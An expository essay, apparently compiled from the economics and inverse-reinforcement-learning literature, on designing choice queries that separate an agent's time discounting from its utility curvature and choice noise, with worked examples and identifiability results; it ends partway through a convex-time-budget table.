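# Designing queries that separate an agent's discount rate from its utility

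## The quantities a query has to tell apart

An intertemporal choice is a decision between outcomes that arrive at different times, such as spending or saving, or working now or studying first. Economists and psychologists use these choices to measure how much people care about the future. Machine learning researchers use them to infer what a person wants, so that software can act on it. For both groups, the same choice can have more than one explanation. Suppose an agent can have $100 today or $200 in a year, and takes the $100. The agent may give little weight to anything a year away. Or it may give next year almost as much weight as today, but the first $100 meets a pressing need and a second $100 would add little.

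Anyone acting for the agent should respond differently to impatience than to a pressing need. An impatient agent will probably also turn down a medical treatment whose benefits take a year to arrive, and a helper might ask whether the agent wants protection against that habit, such as a savings account that locks. An agent with a pressing need may be willing to wait for the treatment, and is helped instead by cheap access to the first $100.

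The same problem affects software that learns from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour in a sequence of decisions, and to do so it has to assume or fit a discount rate. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes this point in discussing AI systems that owe a person a trustee's loyalty, and suggests that correcting inconsistent discounting could be a proper task for such a system as an adviser. The system would first have to diagnose the discounting correctly, and predicting behaviour well does not guarantee that. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still fail to identify what the person values.

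### Utility and the discount function

Utility, u(x), is how much the agent values an outcome x at the moment it arrives. In sequential problems, where each action changes the situation the agent faces next, the usual word is reward. The discount function D(t) is the weight the agent gives to utility that arrives after a delay t, with D(0) = 1. An option that delivers x₀ now, x₁ after one period and so on then has the value

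V = D(0)u(x₀) + D(1)u(x₁) + D(2)u(x₂) + …

Paul Samuelson proposed the exponential version of this model in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes how the model combined psychological motives discussed over the previous century into one number, the discount rate. The paper also distinguishes two meanings of that rate. Time preference is a preference for utility now over the same utility later. Time discounting covers every reason for caring less about a later outcome, including doubt that it will come and the chance that one's tastes will change. A D(t) fitted to choices will usually reflect all of these reasons, so an agent who doubts that anyone will pay the $200 will look impatient.

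In *Measuring Time Preferences*, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) found that more than 60% of the empirical discounting studies in their search had people choose between earlier and later payments. We can read D(t) off such choices only if people spend each payment when it arrives, or if they care about income itself. Cohen and colleagues regard the spending assumption as contrary to both evidence and standard theory. Worked examples with dated payments, including the $100 and $200 above, use it for simplicity.

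The ratio D(t+1)/D(t) is the discount factor at delay t, and the discount rate is the negative of its logarithm. In continuous time, the discount rate is −D′(t)/D(t), the proportional rate at which the weight D(t) falls.

### Three forms of short-sightedness

Exponential discounting sets D(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, or equivalently D(t) = e^(−rt) with γ = e^(−r). The rate r is the same at every delay. Hyperbolic discounting sets D(t) = 1/(1+kt). Its rate is k/(1+kt), which starts at k and falls as the delay grows, and the weight reaches one half at a delay of 1/k. Bounded lookahead gives weight 1 to everything up to step n and weight 0 to everything after it. An agent of this kind is perfectly patient inside its window and blind beyond it. The three can look alike at one delay and differ widely at another:

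| Delay in steps | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | Bounded lookahead, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0 |

The hyperbolic form matters because a falling discount rate leads agents to change their minds. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits one step after that give 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent goes home instead. Only exponential discounting excludes such reversals. People reverse their preferences in experiments, which is the main reason psychologists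 favour the hyperbolic form.

Bounded lookahead has been tested less as a discount function, but a good deal of evidence supports it as a description of planning. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted planners with limited depth to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, and let the depth vary with the situation. The model correctly predicted a 0.647 share of held-out actions on the road and 0.718 on the highway, compared with 0.549 and 0.629 for a standard IRL method with no depth limit. A bare cut-off ignores whatever lies beyond the window, whereas these planners use a learned estimate of it. The gain is in prediction, and Kim and colleagues note that several pairs of reward function and planning process can generate the same behaviour, so the inferred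 depths depend on the modelling assumptions. They do show that cutting off a sum of rewards cannot be rewritten as exponential discounting with a different γ.

The constant-sensitivity model connects the gradual forms of discounting with the abrupt one in a single formula, D(t) = e^(−(αt)^s), where α sets the speed of discounting and s sets its shape. At s = 1 this is exponential discounting. For s above 1 it approaches a rule that counts rewards within a certain span almost equally and ignores rewards outside it. *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package*, the guide to a program for fitting decision models, calls this rule an "extended-present" heuristic.

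### Choice sensitivity

Agents do not always pick the option they value more. The usual way to allow for this is the logit rule, in which the log-odds of choosing option A over option B equal the difference in discounted utility multiplied by a number β:

ln [P(A)/P(B)] = β(V_A − V_B)

β is choice sensitivity. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and as β grows the better option wins almost every time. Psychologists call the same quantity inverse temperature. (Economists often use the letter β for the discount factor instead, a reliable source of confusion.) Its size depends on the units of utility, so the examples here set the utility of $100 to 1 and write u(x) = x^a, with x in hundreds of dollars.

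An agent that always takes its best option can still have a low β if it knows things the observer does not. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how econometrics and machine learning infer preferences, explains how the logit rule follows from such choices. If the hidden factors add a random amount to each option's utility, and these amounts follow an extreme value distribution (a particular bell-like curve), the agent's choices look exactly like logit noise to the observer.

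The logit rule is still an assumption. According to *Time Will Tell* (2018), nobody can infer the structure of preferences from noisy choices alone without assuming something about the noise, though response times can sometimes replace that assumption. The logit rule also makes a very impatient agent look indecisive when both rewards lie in the future. For example, with a = 1 and β = 10, an agent with γ = 0.25 chooses $100 in one year over $200 in two years 78% of the time. That falls to 61% at γ = 0.05 and 52% at γ = 0.01, because both values shrink towards zero and so does the difference between them. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that standard models of noisy choice can violate in this way the expectation that more impatient agents choose the earlier reward more often, and they warn that estimates can be biased as a result.

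### What a "strong preference" can mean

In everyday speech, we say that an agent who takes the early reward has a strong preference for it. "Strong preference" can refer to three different quantities, each of which can be mistaken for a high discount rate.

One quantity is the utility ratio between two goods. Noise aside, an agent chooses a concert tonight over a trip next year whenever u(concert)/u(trip) exceeds D(1), the discount factor for a one-year delay. Heavy discounting of a trip worth twice as much as the concert satisfies this inequality, and so does mild discounting of a trip worth only slightly more.

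Utility curvature concerns amounts of the same good. With u(x) = x^a, an exponent a below 1 means that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. The agent in the opening case takes the $100 if γ, the weight on next year, is below (1/2)^a. That threshold is 0.5 when a = 1, 0.71 when a = 0.5, and 0.84 when a = 0.25. An agent with strongly curved utility can therefore be fairly patient and still refuse to wait for double the money. Frederick and colleagues recount that by 1930 the economist Irving Fisher had used diagrams to show that the rate at which a person trades this year's consumption for next year's reflects both time preference and diminishing marginal utility, and that it reflects time preference alone only where consumption is equal in both years.

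A query also has to separate out choice sensitivity, β. An agent that takes the $100 on 98 occasions out of 100 seems to prefer it strongly. With a = 1, that frequency fits an agent with γ = 0.1 and β = 5, who cares very little about next year, but it fits equally well an agent with γ = 0.45 and β = 40, who thinks the early payment only slightly better and acts on slight differences. Low sensitivity can also mislead. An agent with γ = 0.6 values the $200 more, yet at β = 1 takes the $100 about 45% of the time, and a questioner who sees one such answer may mistake it for impatience.

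Researchers measure sensitivity (β) and discount rate (k) as separate traits. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, which tested people repeatedly, both were stable, with median intraclass correlations of 0.91 for β and 0.93 for k (1 would be perfect stability). But practice made choices more deterministic and shifted the discount rate. A questioner who holds β fixed over a long session could mistake the more deterministic choices for a change in the agent's patience.

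### Learning from an answer

A query is a question, task or environment that someone gives an agent in order to update beliefs about the agent from its answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after the answer equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the two hypotheses.

Two hypotheses could explain why the agent chose $100. The impatient agent has a = 1 and γ = 0.45, and the satiable agent has a = 0.25 and γ = 0.76. Both have β = 10, and the questioner initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. For the impatient agent, the $200 is worth 2 × 0.45 = 0.90 today, so the log-odds of taking the $100 are 10 × (1 − 0.90) = 1 and the probability is 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.72 for the satiable agent. Seeing the agent take the $100 therefore raises the questioner's probability for impatience only from 0.500 to 0.503.

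Suppose the questioner chooses the next question and raises the later payment to $300. The impatient agent values this payment at 1.35, and its probability of still taking the $100 drops to 0.03. The satiable agent values it at almost exactly 1 and takes the $100 with probability 0.50. If the agent takes the $100 again, the odds shift by a factor of 17 toward the satiable hypothesis, whose probability rises to about 0.94. If the agent waits, the probability of the impatient hypothesis rises only to 0.66, because a satiable agent would have waited half the time anyway. One answer to a question can be much more informative than the other, so the question's expected value depends on how likely each answer is.

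The example is easy for the questioner, who knows β and has only two candidates to tell apart. A third candidate with a = 0.25 and γ = 0.82 starts to prefer waiting when the later sum reaches about $222, the same point as the impatient agent. If the questioner didn't know β, changing the later sum would not reliably separate these two agents.

Real applications spread the probability over many combinations of parameters. *Temporal discounting and smoking cessation* describes a procedure that updates beliefs about k and β together after every choice. Evans and colleagues inferred utilities, k, the noise parameter and the agent's beliefs about the world. They applied their method to an agent who goes to a donut shop on two occasions out of three and to a vegetarian cafe on the third. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, because a hyperbolic discounter gives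 in when a route leads past the donuts. A model without that bias inferred that the agent prefers donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. The 0.59 is weak support for a preference, as it rests on three observations. It also depends partly on the prior, since it rises when the prior makes very noisy agents less likely.

Those three visits are passive observations, because the analyst did not choose the situations the agent faced. Passive data can be plentiful. Rawat and Rust mention a model of route preferences built on 110 million Google Maps trips. But if the situations never vary in the respect that separates two hypotheses, more observations of the same kind won't change the odds between them. By choosing the queries, the questioner can supply the missing variation.

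*A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* (Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis, 2023) shows how much the choice of questions matters. The researchers simulated answers from agents with known parameters, fitted models to those answers, and correlated the estimates with the true values. For the exponential and hyperbolic models, the correlations were between 0.33 and 0.51 with a standard 27-item questionnaire, and between 0.85 and 0.98 with 380 questions that crossed many amounts with many delays. The number of questions does not fully explain the improvement, since a set of 300 did considerably worse than the 380. Experimenters had tailored those 300 to each participant to bring out particular effects, and on much of that set most people gave the same answer at least 85% of the time, so their answers provided little information. The high correlations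 also come from models that assume utility is linear in money, and so do not have to estimate the curvature exponent a. The additive utility model does estimate a curvature exponent, and even with the 380 questions, its estimates of at least one parameter correlated below 0.1 with the true values.

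## Why observed choices fit both a short horizon and a strong preference

Two of the agents in the earlier example become willing to wait when the later payment reaches about $222, although one cares nearly twice as much about next year as the other. This happens because, when every option is a single-dated reward (one amount that arrives on one date), choices depend on curvature and discounting only through their ratio.

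### One amount on one date

Take an agent with u(x) = x^a and D(t) = e^(−rt) who chooses between x at time s and a larger amount y at a later time t. Noise aside, it takes the earlier reward if

x^a e^(−rs) > y^a e^(−rt)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r/a > ln(y/x)/(t − s)

The right-hand side contains only amounts and dates, which the questioner sets, so each answer puts a bound on r/a. A long series of questions can narrow that ratio to any precision, but the answers don't constrain r or a separately.

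Suppose the agent is indifferent between $60 today and $100 in a year. Then r/a = ln(100/60) = 0.51. A questioner who assumes linear utility (a = 1) concludes that r = 0.51, so utility a year away has 60% of the weight of utility today. A questioner who assumes a = 0.5 concludes that r = 0.26 and that the weight is 77%. Agents with these two pairs of values would make the same choice between any two single-dated rewards. Both would take $60 today over $150 in two years, for example, and both would wait two years for $200. But utility ten years away has a weight of 0.6% for the agent with a = 1 and 7.8%, or 13 times as much, for the agent with a = 0.5.

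The same ambiguity arises with any discount function, exponential or not. The value of a reward x received at a single time t is the product of a utility and a discount function, u(x)D(t). Raising this product to any positive power c preserves the ranking of the options and gives another product of the same form, u(x)^c D(t)^c. So for every pair of utility and discount function, there is a whole family of other pairs that rank these rewards the same way.

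Under hyperbolic discounting, choices between single dated rewards can separate the discount rate from utility, but only if the questioner assumes D(t) = 1/(1+kt). With utility x^a, indifference between $60 today and $100 in a year gives k = 0.67 if a = 1 and k = 0.29 if a = 0.5. At a delay of ten years, the first agent would want $460 in place of the $60 and the second about $917, so one more question separates them. If the questioner instead allows D(t) = 1/(1+kt)^c, an agent with a = 0.5, k = 0.67 and c = 0.5 matches the agent with a = 1 at every delay. Mixed profiles and gambles are a sounder way to separate the two, because their value is a sum of utilities, and raising a sum to a power is not the same as raising each term to that power and adding.

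### Confident choices and the role of noise

A near-certain choice of the earlier reward can come from heavy discounting or from a strong preference for that reward. An agent that picks the near option 95% of the time has log-odds of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for that option. Under the logit rule, the log-odds equal β times the gap in value, so with β = 9.8 the gap is 0.30. If the later reward has a utility of 1, its value today is D. An agent that discounts heavily (D = 0.3) and gives the near reward a middling utility of 0.6 has this gap. So does an agent that is twice as patient (D = 0.6) and likes the near reward almost as much as the later one, with a utility of 0.9.

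Ten thousand repetitions of the question would fix the 95% to within half a percentage point and leave the two explanations exactly level.

Varying the questions helps more, at least in theory. Under the logit rule, the probability of a choice depends on the size of the gap in value as well as its direction, and the linear and curved agents have different gaps. If each is offered $60 today or $80 in a year, again measuring money in hundreds of dollars, the linear agent with β = 10 takes the $60 about 77% of the time, and so does the curved agent with β = 14.7. If both payments are ten times larger, the linear agent's gap grows tenfold, and it takes the early payment more than 99.99% of the time. The curved agent's gap grows only by the square root of ten, and it takes the early payment about 98% of the time. With enough answers at both scales, a questioner could estimate a, r and β separately.

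That separation depends entirely on an assumption about where the noise enters. The curved agent's value for any option is the square root of the linear agent's value. If the curved agent's log-odds equal β times the difference between the *squares* of its values, it makes every choice with the same probability as a linear agent that follows the ordinary logit rule with the same β. Choices between single-dated rewards therefore cannot show which rule an agent follows.

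Under another reasonable rule, the log-odds depend on the ratio of the two values and equal β[a ln(x/y) + r(t − s)]. Only the products βa and βr appear in this expression, so even a questioner who knows that the agent follows this rule cannot recover r. A fitting program that assumes ordinary logit noise will still report separate estimates of a and r, with standard errors calculated as if that assumption were correct.

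### Sequential decisions: a reward for every discount factor

In sequential problems, the agent's actions affect which states it reaches later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even a complete record of such behaviour in one environment fits any discount factor.

They study an entropy-regularised agent, which maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. The best policy for such an agent (its probability of taking each action in each state) is the logit rule applied to long-run values, and a smaller bonus means a higher β. Write R(i, d) for the reward from action d in state i, and P(j|i, d) for the probability that state j comes next. Write V(i) for the value of being in state i, which is everything the agent expects from there onwards, discounted and with the bonus included. The probability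 π(d|i) that the agent takes action d in state i then satisfies

ln π(d|i) = β[R(i, d) + γ Σⱼ P(j|i, d)V(j) − V(i)]

Solving for the reward gives

R(i, d) = (1/β) ln π(d|i) + V(i) − γ Σⱼ P(j|i, d)V(j)

Given the observed policy, this equation yields a reward R for any γ from 0 up to (but not including) 1 and any choice of value V(i) for each state i. Adding the discounted future value back to R gives action d in state i a long-run value of V(i) + (1/β) ln π(d|i), and applying the logit rule to these values returns the observed policy. Cao and colleagues complete the proof by showing that, for γ below 1, the chosen V is the only value function consistent with this reward.

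A small example shows what the recipe does. An unskilled worker can work or study at each step. Working leaves the worker unskilled. Studying makes the worker skilled from the next step on, and a skilled worker simply works for ever. We observe that the unskilled worker studies 5% of the time, and we take β = 9.8. Suppose we also happen to know that unskilled work gives a reward of 0.6 per step and skilled work gives 1. The recipe then yields a reward for studying at each discount factor:

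| Discount factor γ | Reward for one step of studying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | −3.25 |

The worker with γ = 0 ignores the future and finds studying half as rewarding as work. The worker with γ = 0.9 values the future benefit of skill but strongly dislikes studying. Both make the same choice at every step, however long we observe them.

Doubling the reward for skilled work would leave the short-sighted worker studying 5% of the time, while the patient one would study almost every time. This is why Cao and colleagues insist on finding the reward that the agent actually faces. A reward that only reproduces old behaviour is enough for imitation, but forecasts based on it can be badly wrong when conditions change.

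The example also understates the problem, because it gives two of the three rewards. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 rewards, but the policy contains only 30 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves 10 quantities undetermined if the observer knows γ, one for the value of each state, and 11 if the observer doesn't.

Outside knowledge of the rewards, which the choices can't provide, narrows the range. For example, if we were sure that the reward for studying is no lower than −1, the worker's γ could be no higher than 0.77.

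Some methods implicitly assume a short horizon. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy IRL, a popular family of algorithms, in effect assumes that the probability of an action depends only on its immediate reward. This treats the agent as myopic, so actions taken for future benefit are inferred to be rewarding in themselves. Agents that always take their best action are even harder to interpret, because the observer learns only which action is best in each state. Even a reward of zero everywhere would fit their choices, since it makes any behaviour optimal.

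### The same result in econometrics

Economists reached this conclusion earlier. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe people or firms that repeatedly pick one of a few actions while looking ahead, and the logit version has the same structure as the agents above. In lecture slides, Rust (2003), in *Inverse Problems and Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Structural Models*, restates and proves a theorem from his chapter in the *Handbook of Econometrics*. Fix any discount factor, and let the noise follow the extreme value distribution that underlies the logit rule. If a utility function u(i, d) fits the observed choice probabilities, then so does

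u(i, d) + k(i) − γ Σⱼ P(j|i, d)k(j)

for every possible function k of the state. The proof starts from the fact that choice probabilities reveal only differences in long-run value between the actions available in a state. Adding k(i) to the value of every action in state i leaves those differences alone. The formula then gives the utilities that go with the shifted values.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, show what an analyst must fix in advance to recover an agent's utilities from its choices. They call two sets of parameters observationally equivalent if both predict the same choice probabilities in every state, and they call a model identified if no two different sets are equivalent. Their main proposition is that once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the noise, and the present utility and future value of one reference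 action, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions fits the data. If the analyst fixes them differently, another set of utilities fits equally well. They prove this for two periods and note that the argument extends to any finite number.

The analyst can even set the discount factor to zero and still fit the observed choices. Magnac and Thesmar cite Charles Manski's 1993 proof that any dynamic model of this kind is observationally equivalent to a static one, whose agents don't look ahead. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) also credit Manski with the general point that an analyst can't recover both the discount factor and the payoff function without restricting their form.

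Applied work usually begins by setting the reference action's utility to zero in every state. For a model with J states, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, count J + 1 missing restrictions. Setting these utilities to zero supplies J of them, but not the one that would determine the discount factor. This convention cannot be tested against the data, but it can change what the model predicts when circumstances change.

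Most researchers fill the remaining gap by assuming a discount factor. According to Hao and colleagues, they typically set the annual value between 0.9 and 0.99, whereas several recent studies that estimate it find values below 0.9. Those estimates also need extra assumptions, so they don't settle how patient people are, but they do suggest that the conventional range is a poor default. Hao and colleagues propose narrowing the set of discount factors that fit the observed choices by using restrictions economists already accept, such as payoffs that rise with a state variable or show diminishing returns.

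A good fit doesn't show that the assumed discount factor is right either. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2019) stress that the unrestricted model can reproduce any pattern of choices, whether γ is 0.2 or 0.95. They make more progress with exclusion restrictions, which assume that some change alters future utility but not current utility.

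The noise distribution on Magnac and Thesmar's list matters as much here as it did for dated rewards. *Identification of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models with Nonparametric Distribution of Unobservables* observes that economic theory generally does not specify this distribution. In *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, Norets and Tang (2014) measured how much the inferred payoffs depend on it. They used Rust's model of Harold Zurcher, a maintenance manager who decides each month whether to replace a bus engine. They generated choice probabilities from known payoffs, then checked which payoffs would still fit if the analyst stopped assuming a particular noise distribution. With the discount factor fixed and payoffs required to be linear in mileage, payoffs five times the true size still fitted. Without the linearity requirement, some of the payoffs that fitted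 differed from the truth by a factor of more than a thousand.

Observed choices alone do not identify the discount factor either. Komarova and colleagues obtained a unique value by assuming a parametric form for utility, but such results also require the noise distribution to be known. Abbring and Daljord report Norets and Tang's finding that, with almost no restriction on the noise, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the observed choices.

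Norets and Tang also found that, for most mileages, predictions of how Zurcher would act under changed conditions depended little on the noise distribution. Badly wrong payoffs may therefore be good enough for forecasting, but not for learning what the agent values or how patient it is.

### Agents whose preferences change with time

So far the sequential agents have discounted exponentially. Skalse and Abate extended the analysis to any discount function, including hyperbolic and bounded ones. The hyperbolic agent that buys a gym membership and then prefers to go home is time-inconsistent, meaning its ranking of two plans changes merely because time passes. Every discount function except the exponential can produce such changes, so there is no single answer to which plan is best for these agents.

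Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent that deal with the conflict differently. A *resolute* agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises. A *naïve* agent makes a new best plan at every step and wrongly expects to follow it, so it buys the membership and goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it does not buy the membership. All three behave alike under exponential discounting.

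All three have the same reward function and the same k but show three different patterns of behaviour. The opposite mistake is just as easy. An exponential discounter who likes owning a membership card (a reward of 1) and detests exercise (−40) buys a membership and goes home, exactly as a naïve hyperbolic discounter does, so an observer could mistake the first for the second.

Skalse and Abate add logit noise to each kind of agent to get choice probabilities, then ask what an observer who knows the agent's type, discount function and β could learn about the reward function from unlimited data. They consider only environments that end after a bounded number of steps, because hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that an endless sum of rewards may have no finite value. For naïve and sophisticated agents, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when, in each state, switching from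 one to the other changes the long-run values of all actions by the same amount. This amount can be chosen freely for each state, and it corresponds to Rust's function k(i). With non-exponential discounting, however, no simple formula gives the matching rewards, so one has to work them out backwards from the final step. The ambiguity for resolute agents still has no exact description, because what a resolute agent does in a state can depend on when it arrives there.

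This leftover ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting the same agent in the same environment, but it does matter when someone uses the inferred reward to work out what a more patient agent would do, as an adviser must to correct a client's short-sightedness. Suppose we know that an agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so that D(1) = 0.5, and we watch it choose between some activity and doing nothing. The activity might have a reward of −1 now and 3 at the next step, like exercise, or 2 now and −3 at the next step, like a night of drinking. The agent values the exercise at −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and the drinking at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so it chooses the activity equally often in both cases, whatever its β. For someone with γ = 0.9, however, the exercise is worth 1.7 and the drinking is worth −0.7. So even though we know the discount function exactly, we can't tell from the agent's choices whether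 a patient version of it should continue the activity.

Skalse and Abate prove that whenever an agent's actions can affect which state comes next, any true reward function has an alternative that produces the same observed behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with factor γ. Nearly every environment meets this condition. The only exception is when the agent's own discount factor for the first step equals γ. Even then, if the two discount functions differ at some longer, reachable delay, the same ambiguity arises in at least one environment.

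These are worst-case results about unrestricted reward functions. An observer who knows that the activity is jogging can rule out the drinking explanation, but the theorems show that the choices alone do not reveal the activity. The theorems also do not establish whose interests the adviser should serve. Treating exponential discounting as correct is a judgement about what is good for the agent, and a client who has just gone home from the gym might dispute it.

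### When more data helps

A wide range of plausible discount rates can have three causes, and they call for different responses.

The simplest reason is *too little data*. Suppose the questioner knows that a = 1 and β = 10, and asks the agent to choose between $60 today and $100 in a year. If the true D(1) is 0.6, ten answers give a 95% interval of roughly ±0.12 around it, and a thousand answers give ±0.012. Repeating the same question is therefore enough to fix the problem.

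*Weak identification* means that the competing explanations predict only slightly different answers. The impatient agent (a = 1, γ = 0.45) and the satiable agent (a = 0.25, γ = 0.76) compared earlier are an example. Their answers to the question about $100 today or $200 in a year differ so little that a questioner who starts from even odds would need about 21,000 answers, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the later payment were $300, three to six answers would be enough.

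Nobody will answer the same question 21,000 times, and even that many answers would not solve the problem. If the impatient agent's β were 9.6 instead of 10, it would take the $100 almost exactly as often as the satiable agent does, so a 4% error in the assumed β would hide the difference that the answers were meant to detect. Cao and colleagues warn of a similar problem when recovering a reward function from behaviour under two discount factors or in two environments. This requires solving a system of linear equations, and if the two discount factors or environments are too alike, small errors in the estimated policy cause large errors in the reward.

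*Lack of identification* means that the explanations predict exactly the same answers. This is true of the linear and curved agents when the noise depends on ratios of value, and of the workers with γ = 0 and γ = 0.9. The odds between the explanations then stay at their prior values, however many answers we collect. A Bayesian analysis will still produce a neat distribution for r, but once the data have fixed r/a, the remaining spread comes from the prior.

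Before collecting any answers, a questioner can use simulation to check whether a design needs more data or different questions. The questioner simulates answers from an agent with known parameters, fits the model, and repeats the process with ten times as many answers. If the interval around the estimate shrinks to about a third of its width, the design only needs more data. If the interval barely changes, or the estimate moves whenever the prior does, the questions need to change. When the simulation and the fit use the same noise rule, this check can't reveal that identification depends on that rule, so the questioner should also simulate under one rule and fit under another.

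The impossibility results all concern a fixed set of situations. Rust's slides also include a proposition that if econometricians could run arbitrary experiments on their subjects, including ones that change their beliefs, the subjects' choices would identify the discount factor, utilities, beliefs and noise distribution together.

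## Questions about dated rewards that separate discounting from utility

Indifference between $60 today and $100 in a year fixes only the ratio of the discount rate r to the utility exponent a. It fits both agent A, with linear utility (a = 1) and a weight on next year of D(1) = 0.6, and agent B, with a = 0.5 and D(1) = 0.775. If both discount exponentially, they rank every pair of single-dated rewards the same way. To tell such agents apart, experimental economists have used gambles, payments spread over several dates, and comparisons in which the utility of money cancels out.

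### Measuring utility with gambles

A gamble that pays out today involves no waiting, so the agent's answer depends on utility and not on the discount rate. Suppose the questioner asks what sure payment today would be as good as a 50% chance of $100 today. If the agent maximises expected utility, weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability, the sure payment c satisfies

c^a = 0.5 × 100^a, so a = ln 0.5 / ln(c/100)

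Agent A answers $50 and agent B answers $25. These answers give the questioner each agent's a. Multiplying a by 0.51, the value of r/a from the dated rewards, gives r = 0.51 for A and r = 0.26 for B.

Economists call this joint elicitation. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) used it in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences* to estimate discount rates for the adult Danish population. Cheung (2016) describes the experiment in *Recent Developments in the Experimental Elicitation of Time Preference*. A representative sample of 253 adults chose between 3,000 kroner in a month and a larger sum later, with six delays of up to 24 months and annual interest rates of up to 50%. They also chose between gambles, and each person had a 10% chance of being paid for one of the choices. Under linear utility, the dated choices implied a discount rate of 25.2% a year. The gambles implied an exponent of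 a = 0.26, and correcting for that curvature lowered the rate to 10.1%.

The correction can be a single multiplication. Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2013), in *On Measuring Time Preferences*, gave students both dated choices and gambles, and analysed the answers of 58 of them. Assuming linear utility, they estimated an annual rate of 102.2%, which is r = 0.70 in continuous time. The dated choices determined only r/a, and all the information about a came from the gambles, which gave a = 0.549. Multiplying the two estimates gives r = 0.39, or 47.2% a year, the same rate the researchers report from fitting all the answers together.

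The method therefore depends on interpreting the gambles correctly. An agent with linear utility that treats a 50% chance as if it were a 25% chance also answers $25, and the questioner would mistake its view of probability for curvature in its utility. This problem seems manageable, because in later work that Cheung reviews, the Danish team allowed for distorted probabilities and still attributed most of the risk aversion to utility.

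Joint elicitation's other assumption, that the same utility function governs gambles and waiting, is harder to defend. An agent C might handle dated rewards exactly as A does, with a = 1 and D(1) = 0.6, but have an exponent of 0.5 when it gambles. C's r is 0.51, which the uncorrected estimate gets right, but the questioner hears "$25", applies the correction, and reports 0.26.

### Mixed profiles

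A questioner can avoid gambles by offering payments on more than one date. Suppose the agent must choose between receiving $100 today and receiving $50 today plus $50 in a year.

- Agent A values the $100 at 100 and the split at 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80.
- Agent B values the $100 at √100 = 10 and the split at √50 + 0.775 × √50 = 12.5.

A prefers the $100 and B prefers the split. With β = 10 and the utility of $100 set to 1, A takes the $100 in 88% of cases and B in 7%. Choosing the $100 therefore shifts the odds toward A by a factor of 12, and choosing the split shifts them toward B by a factor of 8. The query still separates A from B under any noise rule that makes an agent usually pick what it prefers, because A will then take the $100 more than half the time and B less than half the time. The earlier attempt to learn from the confidence of single-dated choices failed when the noise rule changed.

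One such choice tells A from B, but it doesn't measure a and D when the candidates are unlimited. Sun (2023), in *Measuring Preferences Over Intertemporal Profiles*, shows that two indifference points are enough, if utility has one curvature parameter and adds up across the two dates. Suppose the agent finds $20 today plus $20 in a year exactly as good as x today alone, and also exactly as good as y in a year alone. Then

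(x/20)^a = 1 + D and D(y/20)^a = 1 + D

Dividing one equation by the other gives D = (x/y)^a, a relation that single-dated rewards already reveal. The size of x adds the information needed to separate D from a. Agent A gives x = $32 and y = $53, while agent B gives x = $63 and y = $105. The ratio x/y is 0.6 for both, but B wants nearly twice as much money to give up the balanced pair. The range of amounts offered matters because an agent like B could refuse every one. In a sample list that Sun prints, the single later payment runs from €60 down to €20, and B would refuse every row when facing a one-year delay.

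A small trade that starts from equal payments isolates the discount factor almost completely, because an extra dollar then adds the same utility on either date before discounting. Starting from $50 today and $50 in a year, A needs about $1.67 next year to give up a dollar today, and B needs about $1.29. So B should accept $49 today and $51.50 in a year, while A should refuse. But the options differ so little in utility that, with β = 10, each agent's choice probabilities are within half a percentage point of 50%. Larger trades give a stronger signal, but the questioner then has to estimate the curvature of utility as well.

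### Convex time budgets

James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger's convex time budget, published in 2012, lets the agent choose how far to spread the money. The paper version that Andreoni and colleagues gave their students has six boxes per question. One row offers anything from $16 today and nothing later to nothing today and $20 later. Their delays were five and nine weeks, but suppose the later date is a year away:

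| Today | In a year | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16.00 | $0 | 16.0 | 4.00 |
| $12.80 | $4 | 15.2 | 5.13 |
| $9.60 | $8 | 14.4 | 5.29 |
| $6.40 | $12 | 13.6 | 5.21 |
| $3.20 | $16 | 12.8 | 4.89 |
| $0 | $20 | 12.0 | 3.46 |

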